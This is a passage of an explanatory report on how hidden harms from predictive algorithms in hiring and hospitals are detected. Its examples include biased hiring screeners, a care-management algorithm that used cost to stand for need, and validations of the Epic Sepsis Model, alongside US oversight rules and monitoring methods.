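# Oversight of AI in health, education and employment: how hidden harms are detected

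## What an opaque harm is and what it takes to detect one

Hospitals, schools and employers use AI systems to help decide which patients get extra care, which pupils count as at risk and which job applicants a recruiter looks at. When such a system misjudges someone, that person usually has no way to find out. Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview for either. The application link ran through Eightfold, which sells hiring software. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action in California, she and another applicant allege that the software scored applicants from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and that applicants could neither see the report behind the score nor correct it. These allegations were still at the pleading stage in late April 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring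 Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

Kistler may have lost to stronger candidates, or the software may have misread her. She can't tell which from the rejection, and neither can a recruiter who never opens low-ranked applications. If the software did misread her, she suffered an *opaque harm*, one that neither the person affected nor the institution using the system can see in a single decision. Such harms show up only in data on many decisions. Two parties hold most of that data: the *developer*, which builds or sells the system, and the *deployer*, which is the hospital, school, employer or agency that uses it.

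### Why a single decision shows so little

A job applicant sees one result and has nothing to compare it with. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a test that made such a comparison. In January and February 2026, the campaign group set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and sent one test candidate to each listing, all ten with the same CV. The scores varied, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. A real applicant would take whichever score came up as a verdict on their CV. Even when a tool scores consistently, an equally accurate model can disagree with it about the same person, a result that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) takes from earlier work on "model multiplicity". A single surprising rejection is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad.

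Checking a prediction requires *ground truth*, the real outcome, such as whether a patient had sepsis. That outcome often comes late or never. A forecast that a pupil will drop out of school can take years to check. An employer learns how the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed. In hospitals, treatment that follows an alert can change the outcome that staff would use to check the alert.

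An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group or one part of the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used screening models from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and the models use the results to mark them "recommend" or "do not recommend" for each job. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a gap too small to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. The vendor's own researchers had published the same kind of aggregate and found no cause for concern. But when each position was analysed separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed a gap large enough to prompt scrutiny, to the disadvantage of Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

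Outsiders cannot run such a check because developers keep their scoring methods secret. Privacy International found little or no explanation on either platform of how CVs are scored, so recruiters know as little about the process as candidates do. Courts do not always order companies to disclose their testing data. In a discrimination suit against Workday, another hiring-software company, a judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

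Many people do not know that there is anything to check. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about AI in their care. Yet 46% were not sure whether a provider had ever used it on them, according to Healthcare Dive's report on Pew's findings. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals were using predictive AI. Jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI either, as suggested by focus groups described in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator. Even some deployers do not know. The ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. These employers did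 not realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### How the harm grows

An opaque harm can grow for as long as nobody notices it. This growth is *compounding*, and it happens in four ways.

A hidden harm can grow simply because the system stays in use. A tool that wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 applicants will have wrongly rejected 20 people after 1,000 applications and 2,000 after 100,000, even if its error rate never changes. The error rate may also rise through *drift*, a change in the people, data or practice around a system that alters how well it performs.

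A harm also spreads when many institutions buy the same product, because a fault in a developer's model can reach every customer who uses it. Eightfold has more than 100 customers, according to the complaint.

Later decisions may depend on earlier ones. The vendor pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any job the person applies for within 330 days, so one bad session can affect all of those applications. Rejections also lengthen unemployment, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that long unemployment lowers the chance of an interview. A mistaken rejection by the tool can therefore make an applicant less likely to get an interview even with an employer that doesn't use it.

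Retraining a model on outcomes it influenced can hide evidence of harm. According to company material quoted in the complaint against Eightfold, its scoring model learns from outcomes such as which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. Suppose an earlier version of such a model scored some type of good applicant too low, and employers passed those applicants over. The next training set records them as unsuccessful, so the new model learns the same mistake. Anyone who checks its predictions against the hiring record will then count the mistake as a correct prediction.

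### One model, many employers

Economists and computer scientists have studied the spread across institutions most closely. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms take turns, in random order, to hire their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. With two firms, under some conditions, each does better with the vendor's ranking whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own rankings, because two independent rankings carry more information than one ranking used twice. Cost also pushes firms towards shared algorithms, since few decision-makers have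 the resources to build their own system, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out.

The people being assessed may face *outcome homogenisation*, in which the same individuals get the same result everywhere they go. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that this increases when systems share components, and Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to look for it among real applicants. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Some people will fail ten times by chance, so the researchers calculated how often ten different applicants, one picked at random for each position, would all fail. Whatever the number of applications, the observed rate of failing all of them was above the corresponding baseline.

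The researchers then ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited each applicant to the kinds of position that similar applicants had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection under 0.1%, compared with 10 under the baseline.

It is hard to say how much of this excess comes from the shared vendor. The study has no measure of applicants' quality, as its authors acknowledge, and a weak applicant will tend to fail at many employers under any sensible screening. The study's comparison case, an earlier field experiment, does not resolve this because its applicants differed little in quality. Economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, using résumés written to be about equally appealing, and the rejections matched the baseline.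 *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the wider problem that estimates of monoculture can "virtually disappear" depending on what an analyst assumes independence would look like.

Researchers also disagree about whether the result would be a harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. If firms do share one, the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. Sharing changes only who is left out, and they see no general reason to expect monoculture to be worse for any particular social group. In their model, firms work down a full ranking until they fill every job. Firms that screen with a fixed cut-off, which is how Bommasani and colleagues treat the pymetrics scores, do not move down the list, so the same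 people can repeatedly miss human review. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a human review that does not end in a job is often worth little to the applicant. That seems right for any single application, but it does not help a good candidate whom the tool has misjudged and a human might have picked out.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture may make discrimination easier to find, because outcomes trace back to one shared ranking instead of an interplay of many. The pymetrics study partly supports this. One vendor's database linked the same applicants' applications across employers, which no employer's own records could do. But the researchers needed the vendor's agreement to see the database, and they did not publish their findings on applications from December 2018 to December 2022 until June 2026.

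### Ways of looking

*Pre-deployment testing* is any check of a system made before anyone uses it on real cases. It can catch faults before they hurt anyone, but it cannot catch drift that occurs after deployment.

*Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use. It can detect drift if the deployer records outcomes and somebody compares them with the predictions.

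In *incident reporting*, people or institutions notify an authority or a public database of particular harms, so it depends on somebody noticing the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that databases built from news reports capture only a fraction of AI harms and cover sudden, dramatic events more than chronic, diffuse ones. A rising count is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use.

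In an *outside audit*, someone independent of the developer and the deployer examines the system or its records. The auditor's access limits what they can find. *Litigation* can force the disclosure of documents, but it requires a plaintiff who already suspects a problem, and it usually starts after the harm has occurred. A *sector regulator* is a public body responsible for one field, such as medical devices or examinations, whether or not AI is involved. Depending on its powers, it may demand evidence before a product goes on sale or gather data from many institutions afterwards.

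### How long a fault takes to show

A worked example puts rough numbers on the difficulty. A hospital uses a tool with a *sensitivity* of 80%, which means that it flags 80% of true cases. Drift then lowers the figure to 70% in one subgroup of patients and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The hospital wants to tell this fall from bad luck. It runs a one-sample test, which compares the share of cases flagged with the fixed figure of 80%, and it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and wants an 80% chance of catching a fall of this size. The number of true cases it needs is

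n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that go with the 5% and the 80%.

Only true cases in the subgroup count towards the 137. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, 10% of them are in the subgroup and 5% of the subgroup are true cases, it records five such cases a month and needs about 27 months to reach 137. Ten such hospitals that use the same tool and pool their records would collect fifty a month and reach 137 in under three months.

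Without group labels, the hospital sees only its overall sensitivity, which falls from 80% to 79% if 5% of all patients are true cases. The same test then needs about 12,700 true cases, which takes 21 years at fifty a month. Incomplete labels also delay detection. Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data. A hospital missing that share of its labels would wait nearly six years, instead of 27 months with complete labels, even if the gaps were random.

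Outcome data matter just as much. A patient the tool missed counts towards its measured sensitivity only if someone later establishes that the patient was ill. A hospital that confirms half of its true cases therefore needs twice as long to collect the same number as a hospital that confirms them all. If the patients the tool missed are less likely to be diagnosed later than those it flagged, the measured sensitivity stays too high however long the hospital waits. Employers normally have no comparable outcome data for the job applicants they reject.

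The 27-month estimate is optimistic because it assumes the old 80% rate is known exactly. A hospital that has to estimate that rate from its own records needs roughly 290 true cases from before the change and another 290 from after it. Even if the old rate is known exactly, by the time one hospital has its 137 cases, the tool has missed about 14 more patients than it would have at that rate. Across ten hospitals that each watch only their own records, that adds up to about 137 extra missed patients, compared with about 14 in total if they pool their records.

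## A hospital algorithm that used cost to stand for need

A hospital can record every patient's race and thousands of outcomes and still miss a harm if it compares an algorithm's predictions with the wrong outcome. For example, US health systems used a commercial algorithm, one of the largest of its kind, to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

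### What the score decided

The score helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems try to keep them for the patients who will benefit most. At the hospital in the study, the software scored each patient every year, using insurance claims from the year before. Anyone above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. The software prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

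Databases don't record how much care a person needs, so the developer trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year instead. Spending was a *proxy label*, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the one that matters.

Using cost to stand for need seemed reasonable. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, and insurers record what that care costs. The programmes are also meant partly to save money, so patients with large future bills looked like the right ones to enrol. Much of the industry took the same view. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so buyers could not learn from that comparison whether cost was the right thing to predict.

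### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were enrolled in risk-based contracts, under which a hospital typically bears part of the cost of its patients' care. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. For each patient and year, the researchers compared the algorithm's score with the number of chronic illnesses the patient had that year.

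At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Clinic measurements and blood tests also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. The gap in systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg. In clinical trials, a gap of that size is associated with a 7.6% difference in deaths from all causes, but the researchers did not count deaths among these patients.

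The researchers then simulated how the gap affected which patients were selected. Starting at the cut-off, they replaced healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, and it only replaced White patients with Black patients, never the reverse. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, nearly double the 14.1% in a model they trained to predict cost.

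### How accurate predictions did the damage

Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One lives near a clinic, can take time off work and sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The other struggles to get to appointments and puts them off, and her care costs $6,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. If the cut-off is $7,000, only the first patient gets a nurse. Comparing the predictions with the actual bills a year later would show no error.

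The figures are invented, but the size of the difference is realistic. In the real data, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They cost less for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but more for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Their data cannot show how much each contributes.

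A standard test for bias in a score is *calibration*. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores from the algorithm had roughly similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with similar scores. Testing the score against cost, the label the developer had chosen, would have revealed little sign of bias against Black patients, even with more data.

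The developer had also left race out of the inputs, but this did not help, because unequal access to care had already shaped the spending figures. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) discuss this approach as "fairness through unawareness". They object that most of the remaining data are biased too, so a modeller must either discard nearly all of them or keep biased data. The researchers did need race to check the algorithm, and they could compare the two groups only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race.

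Retraining could also make the error worse. Care management tends to raise spending on primary care and home health assistance, so in the next round of training data, a patient who was enrolled may look more expensive than an equally ill patient who was not.

### Who had the data to notice

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they made little difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. The researchers calculated that picking patients at random within each score level would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. A doctor considering one patient at a time does not see the sicker patients whom the software never put forward.

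The researchers had the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, along with the bills, diagnoses and test results for the same patients. Outsiders rarely get that much data, and a researcher who sees only the outputs can document a disparity but has to guess at its cause. The same would be true of a regulator without the power to demand linked records, or a buyer whose vendor supplies only a score and an accuracy figure.

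In this case, though, the hospital already held the evidence about its own patients. Somebody had to join the records and check how ill people were at each score. The developer, which the paper does not name, evidently had the data to do the same check without prompting. The researchers contacted it only after finishing their analysis. It then repeated the work on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

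The paper came out in October 2019, four to six years after the period it covered. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would start to run basic audits before a product reached patients. Such audits could have caught this fault, which had been present since the developer chose the label.

In the first repair, the researchers and the developer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data, inputs and training process. The excess of 48,772 conditions fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper also describes an unpaid collaboration to build better labels into a future version of the product. It shows that the repair worked on the developer's data, but does not report which patients gained a place as a result.

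### Does another label just move the error?

Every replacement for cost has its own faults. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed ones, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.94 for White patients, despite being sicker. The count may therefore also understate Black patients' illness, in which case the true gap is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients.

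An algorithm that predicts illness may still miss the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from these programmes, but training an algorithm to predict cost or illness does not test that assumption. A hospital could test it by offering places at random and comparing the results.

Part of the trade-off can be measured. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. None used race as an input. The researchers looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

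| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The total-cost label is the best choice for a hospital that only wants to find its most expensive patients. If the model predicts chronic conditions instead, the patients it ranks highest account for about a quarter less spending. But care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and the chronic-conditions model identifies patients with high avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model does. A model that predicts avoidable costs does better than the total-cost model on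 every measure except total cost.

No label is neutral, but that is a poor defence of this one. It is a better reason to check a model against several outcomes, including some that its developer did not train it to predict. The usual measures of accuracy would not have shown how much the choice of label matters, because all three models perform reasonably well on all three outcomes. The choice among them affects who gets a place much more than it affects accuracy.

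### What US rules require

Two federal rules issued since the study are relevant to this kind of fault, but neither requires a regulator to examine the predictive tool itself before it is sold, as medical device clearance does.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include algorithms. As the American College of Radiology explains, since May 2025 hospitals and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those they identify.

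These duties fall on the deployer, which makes sense given the records the hospital in the study held. Their weakness is that they apply only to tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, so they would probably have covered it, but its racial bias came from the label. A tool with the same bad label but no such inputs would fall only under the general ban, which gives a hospital no particular reason to look for bias.

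The provision on decision tools was still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, but not the section on decision tools. According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the parts the court left in place still applied. The American College of Radiology found HHS's intentions on enforcement unclear after the department removed several online compliance resources and went through a major reorganisation.

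The other rule, HTI-1, dealt with disclosure and came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme for health-record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to show users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to apply risk management to such tools. The rule could affect most US hospitals, since certified software supports care at more than 96% of them, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

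ONC has now withdrawn these requirements through HTI-5, a deregulatory rule released on 26 October 2026. The rule eliminates what the industry calls AI "model cards", Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. As of early December, the disclosure requirements still apply, but only for a few more weeks.

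ONC justified the proposed change by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The point about utility has some merit. A busy doctor is unlikely to work out from a list of 31 facts that a score disadvantages Black patients, and a card for the care-management algorithm could truthfully have listed good accuracy, because the algorithm predicted cost well. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that HTI-1 also covered only tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a risk score separately might therefore have received no card.

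But the cards had been compulsory for only about a year when ONC proposed to drop them, which is little time to show a benefit. They could also help people other than doctors. For example, an analyst who learned from a card that a "health risk" score had been validated against spending would know which comparison to run.

It is less clear whether either rule has made hospitals test for bias. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, cites a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals were using AI, but neither rule applied then. Solaiman also writes that most hospitals and developers have no internal committee to assess the technology. This is only indirect evidence, because a hospital can test a tool without a committee. Isolating the rules' effect would require comparing hospitals' testing before and after 2025. In June 2026, HHS officials said that the health sector had asked the department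 for help evaluating AI tools, according to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*. That October, ONC finalised the removal of the model cards.

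## A sepsis warning system checked after hospitals had adopted it

The care-management algorithm predicted cost accurately, but it caused harm because cost was used as a measure of need. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers published a test in 2021 showing that it predicted sepsis poorly.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patients need antibiotics and fluids quickly. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But early signs such as fever and a fast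 pulse also occur in many milder illnesses, so doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until later.

### How the model reached hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. It built the sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and released it in 2018. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

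The model came as part of Epic's record software (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), so a hospital that already ran Epic did not have to connect a separate product. Hospitals also had reasons to want a warning system, since clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening inpatients for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. They had Epic's own figures as evidence that the model worked. Much health AI falls outside conventional regulation (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026, *From Algorithm to Bedside*), partly because US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from federal clearance.

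### The 2021 test

Researchers at the University of Michigan carried out an *external validation*, a test of a model on people and places not used to build it. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

The researchers first measured how well the model ranked patients, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

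A hospital's choice of alert threshold affects the workload and the number of missed cases, but not the AUC. At a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts on 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught less than twice as many as chance would have.

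Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already acted. Only 183 of the hospital stays the model flagged, or one in 38, involved a patient who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's figures were much better mainly because Epic had defined sepsis differently. It identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. An alert could therefore count as an early success even if a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

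Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. The Michigan test is more relevant to a hospital that wants earlier treatment. But it measured predictions rather than deaths, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed because staff trusted the absence of an alert or grew tired of false alarms.

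Michigan's test appeared about three years after the model's release. It required only a hospital's own patient records and the model's scores for those patients, which hundreds of other customers also had. Those hospitals could not simply adopt Michigan's result, because the first version's AUC in tests elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

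### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals refit the model to their own past patients. The first large multicentre test by outsiders came more than three years later. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had started using the new version. At each site, they chose the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, to compare the sites on other measures.

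| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 9.8% |
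| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% when run silently on the same patients. This comparison is fairer than one with the AUC of 0.63 from 2021, which came from different patients and used another definition of sepsis. The researchers found no sign that the new version worked disproportionately badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group, but they did not measure whether it saved lives.

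Because sepsis is rare, a model with an AUC of 0.92 can still be wrong about four in every five stays it flags. In 10,000 stays at MetroHealth, about 180 involve sepsis, and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags about 4% of the 9,820 stays without sepsis, or 393 stays, so false alarms outnumber true ones almost four to one.

Copying another hospital's alert threshold is also risky. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan would have to lower it to 14 to catch the same share. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict and probably more common at specialist centres such as Michigan.

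Michigan's 60% sensitivity does not cover all sepsis cases, as the last column of the table shows. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. If these patients are counted as missed, sensitivity falls to 42%. No system could have given them much warning, but a hospital that expects alerts for 60% of all its sepsis cases will get fewer.

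Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### The same model with different marks

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and checked it against three standard definitions of sepsis. There were 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another. The AUC for the same model and patients ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. It also depended on the mix of patients. Under the research definition known as Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and many of those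 patients were easy to recognise as low-risk.

A larger difference comes from what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days gets 288 scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model in two ways on 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston.

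In the usual *patient-level* method, each stay counts once. The researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for stays with sepsis, and the highest score at any time for the rest. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

This method favours the model. If a patient sets off false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the calculation leaves out Monday's alarms. The model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, who stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

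In the *prediction-level* method, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true one rose to 24. The researchers also simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts. This lowered the AUC to 0.53, since an early false alarm could mute a later true alert.

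Other hospitals have not seen such a steep drop. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Both groups tested versions refitted to local patients, whereas Tufts used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay. Their result therefore did not reflect the model's higher scores for new arrivals, who are at the greatest risk, and this may explain part of the gap.

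The right measure depends on what the hospital does with the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the patient-level result is a reasonable guide. If every high score interrupts a nurse, the prediction-level result is closer to what the nurse will experience.

### Watching inputs, outputs and outcomes

All of these tests cover a fixed period. To notice later drift, a hospital can monitor the model's input data, its scores, or patient outcomes.

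Monitoring inputs means comparing this week's data with data from a period when the model worked well. Suppose a laboratory starts to report lactate, a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, which makes every value about nine times larger. An automatic check can raise an alarm the same day, without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis. But the check can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the risk of sepsis. If a more dangerous infection starts to circulate, the same temperature and pulse may carry a higher risk than before, while the data look normal. Input checks also raise alarms for harmless changes, such as a new clinic that brings in younger patients.

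Monitoring outputs usually begins with counting alerts. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) recount in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that one sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% during the Covid-19 pandemic and its users temporarily switched it off. If a hospital has 700 stays a week and the model flags 18% of them, it expects 126 flagged stays. Chance alone rarely moves that figure by more than about 20, so a 43% increase, to 180, would be unmistakable within a week. The count doesn't show whether more patients have sepsis or the model has started to mistake another illness for it. A steady count can also hide errors, since a model can miss more cases in one group and raise more false alarms in another without changing the total.

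Hospitals can also track how often staff dismiss alerts. When two Duke University hospitals introduced a simpler early-warning score, a study found that it produced 175,357 alerts and that nurses ignored 86% of them. A high dismissal rate is an early sign of trouble, but staff who are tired of alerts will dismiss good ones too.

Monitoring outcomes is the only method that measures accuracy directly, but it is also the slowest, because someone has to establish which patients had sepsis and then wait for enough cases. Large health systems collect cases faster. Mass General Brigham recorded about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, enough for Dutta and colleagues to recalculate the AUC weekly, and they found no drift in almost six months. A fall in accuracy confined to one small group of patients could take a single hospital years to confirm, as the earlier sample-size example showed.

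Because each method misses something, a hospital needs fast checks on inputs and outputs as well as slower checks on outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* describes monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive" and calls for statistical tests that need fewer confirmed outcomes. The Paragon Health Institute proposes retesting AI devices less often as they prove stable. That would save money, but a sudden change just after a test could go unnoticed until the next one unless the hospital also watched inputs and outputs.

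### When treatment hides success

A deeper problem with outcome monitoring is that warnings are meant to change patients' outcomes, which are also the evidence for whether the warnings were right.

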